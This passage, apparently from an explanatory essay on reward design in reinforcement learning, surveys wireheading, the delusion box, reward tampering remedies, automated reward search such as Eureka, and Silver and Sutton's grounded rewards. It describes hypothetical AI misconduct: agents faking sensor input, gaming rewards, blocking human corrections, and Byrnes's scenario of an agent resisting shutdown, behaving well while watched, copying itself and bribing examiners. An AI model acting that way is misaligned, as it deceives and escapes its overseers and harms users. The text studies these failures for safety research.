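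The 2 in the second candidate was also a choice. If that candidate were the drone's only goal, changing the 2 to 0.2 would only rescale its utility function and leave its behaviour the same. But the scale matters in a mixture, and with 0.2 an uninformed drone would fly home instead. A function that isn't on the list can never gain weight, so if neither candidate depends on the sandwich's condition, the customer's complaints can't teach the drone to keep it dry.

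Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to any continuous utility function on histories and proved that a best policy then exists. Continuity rules out cases like a button that gives utility 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Without discounting, the agent always gets more by waiting one more step, so no policy is best.

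Wyeth and Hutter leave the content of the utility function to the user, but the user must also choose how to value a history that ends early. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each use has a 50 percent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, while always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if nothing counts after the end. Wyeth and Hutter propose an alternative rule that fills in the missing steps with the worst available reward, here 1. Under that rule, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and becomes the better one.

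### Two worlds with the same screen

As with the heater's thermometer, two different worlds can look the same to an agent. Suppose a warehouse robot's task is to load a truck, and its camera shows only a screen that reads either "loading" or "done". After 40 steps of loading, a scale under the truck switches the screen to "done". The robot can also switch it in a single step by typing "done" on a keypad. The robot can therefore see "done" whether the truck is full or empty.

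Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step with "done" on the screen. In a shift of 100 steps, loading the truck earns 60 and typing earns 99. No reward that depends only on the current reading makes loading the truck the only best policy. If "done" gives more than "loading", typing is best because it brings the higher reward sooner. If "done" gives less, the robot should never finish. If both give the same, every policy is optimal.

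The AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes a more general version of this argument in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*. He imagines a wise and moral person who considers each camera image at length and rates how good it is. Even these ratings would be inadequate rewards, because different worlds can produce the same image. For example, a picture of people dying might show real deaths or be an expert forgery.

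Turner concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in a particular environment. A summary posted below his essay describes a robot that is meant to gather blue blocks and is rewarded for seeing blue. That reward may work if the robot can only move blocks, but not if it also has blue paint. In the warehouse, the reward for "done" would work if someone removed the keypad.

The argument applies to far-sighted agents that see only part of the world and are rewarded for what they currently observe. Turner thinks the problem probably eases when observations are rich, and he exempts methods in which people judge whole sequences of events. Rewards on full histories are also more flexible. The warehouse designer could make loading the better option by subtracting more than 39 for typing. But the designer has to think of each trick before penalizing it. If the robot could also drag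 a heavy pallet onto the scale in five steps and earn 95, the designer would need a second penalty of more than 35.

### The delusion box

Typing on the keypad at least changes the real screen. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents that can change what reaches their sensors. Their *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box, and the program can replace the real observation with any other. The warehouse robot could use the box to see "done" forever while the real screen still showed "loading".

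Ring and Orseau compared four AIXI-like agents. The first, a reinforcement learner, programs the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it is unsure whether the box exists, assigns probability p to its existence, and expects an average reward r from honest work if it does exist. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since it can earn no more than 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore tries the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If honest work earns 0.6, as loading the truck does, the threshold is about 0.71.

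The second agent's goal is defined by its observations, so it uses the box if faking the right observations is faster than achieving the goal. The third tries to predict its observations, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only the fourth, a knowledge seeker, avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises as it rules out possible worlds, and fake observations give it no information about the world outside.

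The four agents share a decision rule and differ only in their utility functions and how they weigh future steps. The knowledge seeker's utility function leads it to avoid the delusion box, and Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it would have no reason to load a truck unless it would learn something by doing so. Ring and Orseau also rely partly on informal arguments and assume that the agent has explored enough to learn about the box.

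In reply, Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. If the robot's model includes both the truck and the box, the robot can predict that a fake feed will leave the truck empty, and a utility function on the model can give that outcome a low value. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard notes that agents with bad models have simpler and more serious failures, such as killing themselves by mistaking a weapon for a harmless object.

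### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy studied agents that don't see their reward. One of her examples is someone who donates money to save a life in Africa and may never see the result.

Kosoy first shows that some rewards of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same observations and disagree only about which of two hidden states earns a reward. The best policy depends on which hypothesis is true, but the agent cannot learn this from experience.

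Kosoy's solution is to define a state by how probable each future observation would be under every course of action. She calls this an *instrumental state*. She proves that, for any reward that depends continuously on this state and respects averages over lotteries, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began.

The experiment may interfere with the agent's goal. In another of her examples, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a box with a shuttered window. Opening the shutter shows the metal inside, but it also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent can look occasionally to learn what the levers do, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it usually can't see what it is making.

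Suppose the robot in the warehouse can look into the truck, but doing so spills the crates. A reward for the truck's contents now distinguishes the two worlds, because in one of them the robot would find no crates if it looked, so typing "done" earns nothing. But if the robot permanently altered its camera feed to show a full truck every time it looked, an empty truck would have the same observable consequences as a full one. By Kosoy's definition, the two would be the same state and have the same reward.

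Kosoy points out that if the reward could also depend on the history, any policy could be optimal, and considers her narrower class a better model of goal-directed behaviour. That class still includes opposite goals, since looking into the truck can equally serve as a test for a reward that favours empty trucks.

### Protecting a reward and choosing one

Everitt and Hutter classify failures and remedies under three arrangements: the designer programs the reward function in advance, a person gives the reward directly, or the agent keeps learning the reward function from data that people provide. Some of their remedies protect a given reward from tampering, and others help to choose one:

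| Remedy | How it works | Protects or chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation optimization | The agent scores imagined futures with its current reward function | Protects |
| Self-corruption awareness | The agent allows for the possibility that its actions will change its own goals | Protects |
| Action-observation grounding | The agent plans only over its original actions and observations | Protects in part |
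| Human in the loop | People keep supplying data about what to reward | Helps to choose, protects in part |
| Decoupled reward data | People supply data about situations other than the present one | Both |
| Stationary reward function | The agent ignores future data when it evaluates a plan | Protects the data |
| Integrated Bayesian reward predictor | One set of beliefs covers both the world and the right reward | Protects the data |
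| Corruption detection | The agent rejects plans that would predictably shift beliefs about the reward | Protects the data |
| Counterfactual reward function | The agent uses the data it would have received under a default policy | Protects the data |

Suppose the warehouse robot could set the variable that stores its reward to a million. An ordinary reward maximizer would do it. With simulation optimization, the robot uses its current reward function to score the screen readings it predicts, and changing the variable doesn't affect those readings, so it doesn't raise the score. But the current function still gives 99 for typing "done" and 60 for loading, so the robot types "done".

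Action-observation grounding addresses a more elaborate trick, in which an agent builds a second set of sensors and limbs and uses them to control what its original sensors observe. A grounded agent doesn't consider such plans, but it may still use its original actions to fool those sensors. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that these tools don't solve the problem of a misspecified reward function that the designer programs in advance, so they turn to agents that keep learning.

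Protecting the current reward function can interfere with choosing a better one. If an agent judges plans by its current reward function and knows that new data will change that function, it has a reason to block the data, perhaps by incapacitating the people who send it. Everitt and Hutter suggest using a stationary reward function only in agents that ignore changes to their own goals. Such an agent accepts corrections, but it doesn't defend its reward function against hackers.

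The integrated Bayesian design has essentially the same form as Dewey's value learner. Everitt and Hutter prove that it has no direct incentive to corrupt its data, because a Bayesian agent can't expect new evidence to push its beliefs in a particular direction. Corruption detection uses this property as a test. The sandwich drone gives the workplace candidate a probability of 0.5. Asking the customer is equally likely to change that probability to 1 or 0, so its expected value stays at 0.5 and the test allows asking. Under the rule that treats every message as genuine, a forgery would be certain to raise the probability to 1, so the test forbids it. The test works the same way if both candidates are wrong.

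Decoupled data, which includes feedback on situations other than the current one, helps more with choosing a utility function. If the agent only receives a reward for its current situation, it can't tell whether a high reward comes from good work or tampering. A person who can also comment on other situations might explain that an empty truck is worthless even when the screen reads "done". With enough such data, the agent can work out the right utility function even if some of the data is false. Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich the data has to be and how to build a system intelligent enough to interpret it.

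## Programs that search for a reward function

A program can take over the designer's trial and error and test far more reward functions, if it has a way to score the agents it trains. Such programs now find good rewards for many simulated robot tasks, but somebody still has to supply the scoring method.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into a search problem. It has four parts:

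- an *environment*, or a range of environments, in which the agent will act
- a *space of candidate rewards* to choose from
- a *learning algorithm*, which produces a policy from each candidate
- a *design standard*, which scores the resulting behaviour

Singh and colleagues call the standard a fitness function, by analogy with evolution. If F is the standard and A(R) is the policy that the algorithm learns from reward function R, the problem is to find the R that maximizes F(A(R)). The agent learns only from R, not from F. The search program may not have a formula for F. In the version of the problem in *STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the program can only submit a policy and get back a score.

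### When copying the standard fails

One might expect the best reward to be the standard itself. Singh and colleagues tested this on the hunger-and-thirst task that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants, but with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The standard counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry and gives no credit for drinking, although the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. A program tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

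| Agent's condition | Standard | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, this reward penalizes thirst by 0.04, although the standard ignores thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best of those ignoring thirst had this kind of penalty. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal because agents that gained too much from drinking didn't eat often enough.

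A reward that copied the standard directly, giving 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. The same reward worked with the algorithms available to Booth's participants, so the failure depends on the learner. The learner here starts with estimates near zero for every action. If ordinary steps carry a small penalty, its estimates for the actions it has tried soon fall below those for untried actions, so it explores. Singh and colleagues think the copied standard failed because a reward of 0 does not prompt this exploration.

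Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a more extreme case in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors, and can't see the worm until the bird reaches it. When the bird eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. Performance is measured by the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random. The bird planned with a learned model based on the false assumption that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it expected food where it had found food before and got stuck. The best reward the search found had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions that the bird hadn't taken recently from the same position. With that reward, the bird kept checking the corridors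 and ate 408.7 worms.

### Stating the task and helping the agent learn it

A reward function usually serves two purposes. It specifies what the designer wants, and it helps the agent learn to do it. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls these evaluation and guidance. In the reward design problem, the standard is used for evaluation and the reward for guidance.

Separating them helps only an agent that is limited in some way. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching and eating a worm could require planning 8 steps ahead. Birds that planned fewer than 8 steps ahead ate more with a specially chosen reward, except for the bird that didn't plan at all, which moved at random whatever the reward. For birds that planned 8 or more steps ahead, a reward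 for eating alone was optimal.

Potential-based shaping also guides learning, but its guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't help the bird that can't see the worm. Because the bird's model is faulty, the policy that looks best under the reward for eating gets the bird stuck, so it needs a reward that changes its behaviour permanently.

The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, and a designer who improves the learning algorithm may have to search again. The task is also hard to infer from the reward. Anyone who saw only the weights 0.147 and 0.989 would conclude that the designer wanted the bird to explore.

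Searching takes computing time that the agent could otherwise spend on planning. Bratman and colleagues found that even when total computing time was fixed, agents in several small test worlds and in the board game Othello did better when they spent part of that time searching for a better reward function.

### How Eureka writes rewards

In these early experiments the candidates were short lists of numbers. Robot tasks need something richer, since a simulation of two robot hands may return more than 400 numbers at each step and the designer must decide which of them to use and how. *Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, handed this work to a language model:

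1. The program gives the model a description of the task in words and the source code of the environment, which shows what a reward could depend on.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
3. The program trains an agent on each of them and scores the resulting policies with F.
4. It takes the reward function with the best score and summarizes in text how the training went.
5. It adds this summary to the model's instructions, and the model writes 16 revised versions.

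After five rounds, the program returns the best of the 80 candidates. Each round includes 16 candidates because some of them don't run. If each candidate independently had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash would be 1 in 65,536.

Using GPT-4, Eureka generated rewards that outperformed ones written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. The standard F was an input in every case, so someone had to define success before the search began.

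### Useless rewards and gamed ones

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, examined what goes wrong in such searches. They ran Eureka and a newer method called URDP, which adds a statistical search for the weights, on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated hands. Both methods used the same recent language model. Yang and colleagues then counted two kinds of failure among the reward functions that each method generated:

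| Method | No useful learning signal | Gamed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In the first kind of failure, both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero throughout training. For example, a language model may reward the speed at which a pot is rising when the task is to lift it, but the speed fluctuates so much that the agent learns little from it. In the second kind, the agent earned a high reward but failed the task. When the task was to open a pair of scissors, one reward included a term for how open they were, and the agent collected it by holding them slightly open.

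These percentages describe the reward functions Eureka generated, so they don't mean that a tenth of its final rewards were gamed. A search can discard a gamed reward function if the success rate reveals the gaming, which is possible because the success rate is separate from the reward.

Yang and colleagues tried to keep the language model from proposing such rewards. They took about 140 reward functions from 14 of the tasks and split them into components such as object position and contact force. They then trained agents with 30 different sets of weights for each function, or 4,200 training runs, and recorded how well each agent did. They used these results and detailed recordings of the agents' movements to build a causal graph, a map of which components affect one another and which affect success. For a new task, they give the language model this graph and tell it to assign zero weight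 to any component that has no path to success in the graph.

On the six tasks left out of this preparation, the method reached an average success rate of 0.85 without any rounds of revision. The average was 0.09 when a language model instead guessed the graph from the task description. Yang and colleagues also recorded people operating a real robot, with 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks. When they paired successful attempts with failed ones, rewards written with the graph scored the success higher in about 96 percent of pairs, compared with 54 percent for rewards written without it, which is barely better than chance.

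The graph saves time on each new task by moving most of the work to an earlier stage. Preparing it took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors, whereas Eureka needed four rounds of revision per task at about an hour each. The graph therefore saves time overall only after about 13 new tasks, not counting what it took to generate the original 140 functions. It also can't be used for quantities it doesn't contain, such as the flow of a liquid. Its information about what leads to success comes from 4,200 runs that had already been scored against a design standard.

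### Reusing parts of a reward

Another weakness of Eureka is that the language model rewrites the whole reward function in each round and may throw away a part that worked. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward modules, each with a name, description and code. A reward function is a weighted sum of these modules. The weights depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely each module's reward tracked performance in earlier training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the program goes back to the previous pool.

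Over 17 tasks, this method's average score was higher than the best rival's by 25.2 percent in locomotion and 6.6 percent in manipulation. The manipulation result is weaker than its average suggests, because the method came first on only 2 of the 10 manipulation tasks, and its lead over Eureka shrinks to about 1 percent without the pot-lifting task.

The tests also revealed a problem with searching against any standard, because a search that compares many candidates on a rough estimate will tend to pick some that were merely lucky. To save time, the program scores each candidate after a short training run, while the final test uses a run more than six times as long. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of their method, the search often chose rewards that did well in the short runs but worse in the final test. This resembles the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in people.

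### The choice moves to the standard

Even a program that searched perfectly would need a standard for comparing reward functions, and different standards lead it to choose different ones. The three reward functions for the heater controller gave 1 for warmth and subtracted 0, 0.4 or 1.5 for heating. If the standard counts warm steps, the search will choose one of the first two, and the controller will heat all the time. If the standard also subtracts 2 for each step of heating, to reflect the fuel bill, the search will choose the third, and the controller will never heat. The environment, the candidates and the learning algorithm are the same in both cases.

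A bad standard can undo the search's main protection against gaming. If a program had searched for a CoastRunners reward using the game score as its standard, it would have kept any reward that made the boat circle in the lagoon, whereas using finishing position would have led it to reject such rewards. The driving benchmark Jaeger and colleagues used has a similar problem, since a car that crashes halfway can score more than a parked one.

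Bratman and colleagues state that their problem assumes the designer's objective is known. Another program could search for that objective, but it would need an objective of its own. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, considers whether artificial evolution could supply rewards without human help. He thinks it might work, slowly, but asks where evolution would get its fitness function, and concludes that people would remain the final judges of whether the resulting behaviour was good.

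### When a standard is easier to state

A defender of these methods can reply that supplying a standard is often much easier than writing a reward. The standard applies only to the finished behaviour and needn't help an untrained agent improve, so it can be as simple as whether the scissors ended up open. A person can even apply it by watching the agent, without writing a formula.

The difference can be large in games. In Dota, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other, the standard is winning. When OpenAI trained an agent with only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing, it learned about ten times more slowly than with a reward that Dota experts had assembled from many signals in the game. Designing the experts' reward took judgement, but nobody had to deliberate about the standard. In Go, even the standard took some care, because human players sometimes disagree about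 how to score a finished position. The programmers had to adopt rules that give every position a definite score.

The reply therefore works best when success is a definite event that a program or a person can recognize, and when little else about the behaviour matters. Opening scissors in a simulation meets both conditions. On a real workbench, the designer would also care whether the robot bent the blades or cut somebody, so the standard would have to include those outcomes.

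Searching for a reward function works less well when the designer has several competing goals. Mathewson describes how Sony's researchers trained an agent to race in Gran Turismo. They wanted it to win while respecting rules of sportsmanship that nobody had fully specified, so scoring it only on wins would have left out part of the task. Wu and colleagues score their running robots on qualities such as speed, stability and energy use. To combine these into one score, somebody has to decide how much stability to give up for an extra metre per second, which is the same kind of decision as setting a collision penalty.

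## Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

A search program such as Eureka can't start until somebody defines success. David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, propose basing rewards on measured results in the world, such as hours of sleep, sales or exam marks. They call these *grounded rewards*. They made the proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter released in April 2025, where they argue that AI agents will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

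### Judging results instead of plans

Developers of language models often get rewards from human experts, who rate a model's answer or pick the best of several. Silver and Sutton call this *human prejudgement* because the expert judges the answer without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. A doctor might rate a health assistant's exercise plan and never learn whether the user got fitter.

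Silver and Sutton think that rewarding a system according to human ratings of its plans limits how well it can perform. Suppose a tutoring program finds an odd way to teach Spanish verbs that works better than the usual drills. A teacher rating lesson plans might give it 3 out of 10 and the drills 8, so training would push the program back to the drills. If the reward is instead the student's exam result, the odd method gets the higher reward once students have tried it.

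People can still provide grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is measuring a result, whereas an expert who rates the recipe is predicting one. Silver and Sutton also mention users who report how tired they are after exercise or how much a headache hurts.

The chapter also explains why most researchers switched from reinforcement learning to language models. Reinforcement learning had its great successes in games and simulators, which Silver and Sutton describe as "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards". The real world has open-ended problems and many rewards that seem ill-defined, and the success of agents trained in simulators did not carry over to it. Language models could handle a much wider range of tasks. By this account, the difficulty of saying what to reward helped keep reinforcement learning out of the real world. Silver and Sutton reply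 that an agent with rich connections to the world will have plenty of signals to draw on.

### Twenty-three signals

Silver and Sutton list 23 examples of grounded rewards. Some concern money (cost, profit, sales, income) or the body (hunger, health metrics, pleasure and pain). Others measure popularity (visits, likes) or performance (error rates, speed, exam results). The list also includes climate metrics, economic indicators, power and energy consumption. They add that there are countless other signals, including specific events and features computed from raw sequences of observations and actions.

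That last addition removes almost every restriction, because a reward computed from such features can make any deterministic policy optimal, including the useless heater controller that ignores the temperature.

The named signals are more sensible, but naming a signal doesn't settle whether to reward an increase or a decrease. A dieter wants less hunger, while a doctor treating a patient with no appetite wants more. A household wants to cut its energy consumption, but a company that sells electricity may want its customers to use more. "Success" has to be defined before it can be measured. Profit has to be measured over a chosen period, because skipping repairs to a factory can raise this year's profit and lower the total over ten years.

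### One signal for each agent

Silver and Sutton first consider building many agents, each maximizing a single signal. The idea comes from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote. The paper hypothesizes that we can understand intelligence, and all its associated abilities, as serving to maximize reward.

To do well, a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger has to recognize good nuts, decide where to store them, remember where they are, and bluff other squirrels so that they don't steal the nuts. Nobody needs to reward perception, planning, memory and social skill separately, because the squirrel needs them all to eat. On a smaller scale, AlphaZero learned new openings and how to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded it for either.

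Silver and colleagues know that a reward can be chosen to produce any particular behaviour. They make the stronger claim that many different simple rewards would each produce general intelligence in a rich enough environment. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent new technology or build a corporation. They conclude that the route to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". This is a conjecture, and they offer no guarantee about how quickly such an agent would learn.

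If the conjecture is right, an agent's intelligence is no evidence that its designer chose a good reward. A pebble corporation and a medical charity might need equally clever managers. Silver and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot would learn to see and handle utensils whether its reward was for cleanliness, healthy eating or the user's enjoyment of food. But a robot rewarded only for cleanliness would earn the most reward if nobody cooked, and one rewarded only for enjoyment might fry everything, even if that made the meals unhealthy.

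In the later chapter, Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing a single signal does not seem to suit a general-purpose AI that people can steer towards whatever they want.

### Steps against sleep

They therefore sketch a second design, in which a neural network computes the reward. The network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, that number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be their Spanish exam result. The user's feedback could also adjust the network over time.

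The fitness goal shows how much the network has to decide. Suppose it uses only steps and sleep, and the reward is the number of steps in thousands plus w times the hours of sleep. Here are three daily plans:

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 5 | Reward if w = 5 and steps count only up to 10 thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 16 | 48 | 48 |
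| B | 20 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 30 | 4 | 34 | 50 | 30 |

Plan A earns 8 + 8w and plan B earns 20 + 5w. They are equal when w is 4, which makes an hour of sleep worth 4,000 steps. Plan B earns more when w is below 4, and plan A earns more when it is above 4. Even if a tracker counted every step and timed every minute of sleep without error, its readings wouldn't determine what w should be.

Further measurements can help, but only if somebody has chosen another goal. Suppose a study finds that an extra hour of sleep lowers this user's resting heart rate as much as 5,000 extra steps do. If a lower resting heart rate is all that matters, w should be 5 and A is better than B. But a user training for a long hike next month might still prefer B.

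The shape of the formula matters as well. A designer who compares only A and B might be satisfied with a w of 5, but an agent looking for the highest reward would find plan C, which leaves the user with four hours of sleep. Because the reward adds the two terms, enough walking can make up for any loss of sleep. Counting steps only up to 10 thousand, a limit the designer also has to choose, fixes this and puts A well ahead. It also lowers the value of w at which A overtakes B from 4 to about 0.67.

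A language model could often fill in sensible values for w, using a rough estimate of how much people value sleep. Those values would come from what people have written about their lives, not from the tracker. They wouldn't bring back the ceiling that Silver and Sutton object to, because people's judgement would settle only what the user wants, and the agent could still discover new ways to achieve it.

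### Paint shakers and Spanish exams

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but he thinks their proposal for rewards would be disastrous. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he takes each suggested reward and asks how a very capable agent could maximize it.

If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose the shaker registers 100 thousand steps while the user sleeps for eight hours. The reward is then 100 + 8w, which is higher than plan A's at every value of w. Capping the count at 10 thousand steps doesn't help, since the shaker still earns 10 + 8w without the user exercising. The reward function needs another input that distinguishes walking from shaking.

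Byrnes also imagines an agent that forces the user into "eternal cardio training on pain of death" and stops anyone from switching it off. The tracker is accurate here because the user really is walking, so the reward would stay high even with a better sensor. The designer has to decide that the user's consent matters, find a way to measure it, and choose how to weigh it against steps.

His objection to the Spanish reward concerns long-term plans. Suppose the user wants to learn Spanish over five years and the reward is the exam result at the end. The agent could make modified copies of itself that earn or steal as much money as possible around the world. It could spend the money on tutors, on training better AI systems or on research into teaching Spanish. It could also bribe or threaten the examiner.

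Suppose that honest tutoring leads to an expected mark of 85 and that stolen money would raise it to 86. If the reward is the mark, theft adds 1 and subtracts nothing, because nothing outside the exam affects the reward. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so the same incentive would remain if the Spanish exam were replaced with a French one or a sales target. The paper on pebbles describes similar plans, such as persuading people to help and building a corporation, but presents them as signs of intelligence.

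Byrnes thinks that limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger. But the agent would then lose long-term planning, which Silver and Sutton present as one of the main benefits of their approach. Byrnes reluctantly agrees with them that general intelligence probably requires long-term planning.

Designers could also try to fix these problems by trial and error, as driving teams do. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to work for some time but eventually fail, because an agent that plans well enough will foresee that its designers may switch it off or change it. It could then behave well in front of them while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere.

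A commenter on the essay is more hopeful, and thinks that if agents keep producing research papers that look good and don't work, companies will have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems. That work would also benefit safety. Byrnes replies that a company can often avoid the problem by waiting. It could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars and give the reward only after the money has arrived and people have checked how the agent got it. The resulting agent could be very profitable without caring about anybody's welfare. He accepts that waiting works less well for research on AI safety, where mistaken arguments can convince people for years.

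The disagreement is partly about how easy it is to check results. Money in a bank account is easy to check, but a user who passes a Spanish exam may never find out that a copy of the tutor robbed someone on another continent.

Byrnes's scenarios also differ in how much they require of the agent. The paint shaker takes little ingenuity and resembles the CoastRunners boat, which exploited an easy-to-find loophole. The Spanish scenario requires an agent that can run secret operations for years. The agent must also have learned a goal that tracks the reward fairly closely, which goal misgeneralisation might prevent. Byrnes thinks it is possible but unlikely that errors from misgeneralisation would cancel out those from a badly chosen reward, and that Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect this.

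### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Many of the 23 signals measure things people want mainly for what they lead to. Steps are a means to health, exam results to speaking Spanish, and income to whatever the money buys. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewarding such means can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though it encourages the agent to make progress in the way a person would.

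Their example has three situations. In the *common state*, the true reward is 0. The *instrumental goal* is an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1. The *terminal goal* has a large reward, say 100. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds on a small fraction of steps, say 1 percent, and reaches the instrumental goal. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state.

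The best policy is to keep moving. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The total reward per cycle is 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designer sets the reward for the stepping stone at 5, because reaching it is a sign of progress. An agent that stays there gets 5 on every step, while an agent that keeps completing the cycle gets 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. Training therefore favours staying on the stepping stone forever, even though the true reward for doing so is −1 on every step, and no policy can do worse. In this example, any reward above 0.99 for the stepping stone has the same effect, and 0.99 is less than 1 percent of the reward for the terminal goal.

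Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

- The agent can't often return to the situations with high reward.
- The agent can often return to some other situation that is valuable for what it leads to but has a true reward well below average.

They illustrate the danger with an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute, then for longer periods. Suppose the therapist's reward function gives credit for each short success. Because the rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, the therapist can collect more by asking for one-minute successes indefinitely and never curing the patient.

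A Spanish tutor could have the same problem. Suppose the user takes the final exam once and then stops using the tutor, and the reward function also gives a few points for every practice test. Without discounting, the tutor always gains by postponing the exam for another day of practice.

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the example with three situations. The theorem assumes that the designer's reward is a blend of the true reward and the value of each situation, meaning the future reward it leads to. They say that real reward functions are unlikely to fit this definition exactly. Some grounded signals also fall outside the two conditions. For example, if a shopkeeper wants a steady income and the agent's reward is daily profit, the agent can earn that reward every day and has no stepping stone to get stuck on.

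The problem can arise even if nobody deliberately rewards means, because a program may learn the reward from people's choices. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard method of learning rewards can mistake the second case for the first. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but an agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A network that learned from users' choices how to weigh steps and sleep could make the same mistake.

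Sutton has long known about this danger. His textbook with Andrew Barto, which Marklund and colleagues quote, warns that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. He prefers to reward only the real goal and let the agent's value function learn which steps lead to it. In chess, capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and this increase reinforces the move even though the only reward comes at the end of the game.

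That solution requires a signal for the end itself, which is often harder to measure than the means. A phone can count a user's steps today, but it may take decades to learn whether they improved the user's health. A designer who rewards health instead of steps therefore gives up frequent feedback about a means for much later feedback about the end.

### What grounding contributes

Silver and Sutton present their design as a sketch and say that other approaches may be possible. They expect learning from experience to increase some safety risks, because people have fewer chances to step in when agents pursue long-term goals on their own. They also write that adapting the reward over time brings "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls their analysis cursory but credits them with having a proposal, which he says most researchers in the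 field lack. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be.

Their argument against prejudgement is strong where experts share a mistaken belief. They suggest that an AI trained 300 years ago to match expert answers might have explained the physical world with Newton's mechanics and inherited its errors. People moved beyond those ideas by doing experiments and observing the results. AlphaZero, which had no experts rating its moves, likewise found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a response to the chapter, agrees that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge can't reliably discover what people don't already know.

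This advantage is greatest when the measurement is close to what people want. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could look for stronger materials with a reward based on measurements from a simulator. A material that experts would have dismissed can then earn a high reward if it performs well in the simulation. Even so, they mention two possible measurements, tensile strength (how much pull a material withstands before it breaks) and Young's modulus (how stiff it is). An engineer designing a climbing rope wants some stretch, while one designing a bridge needs more stiffness, so they should use different reward functions even if they use the same simulator.

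### Sutton's answer in 2025

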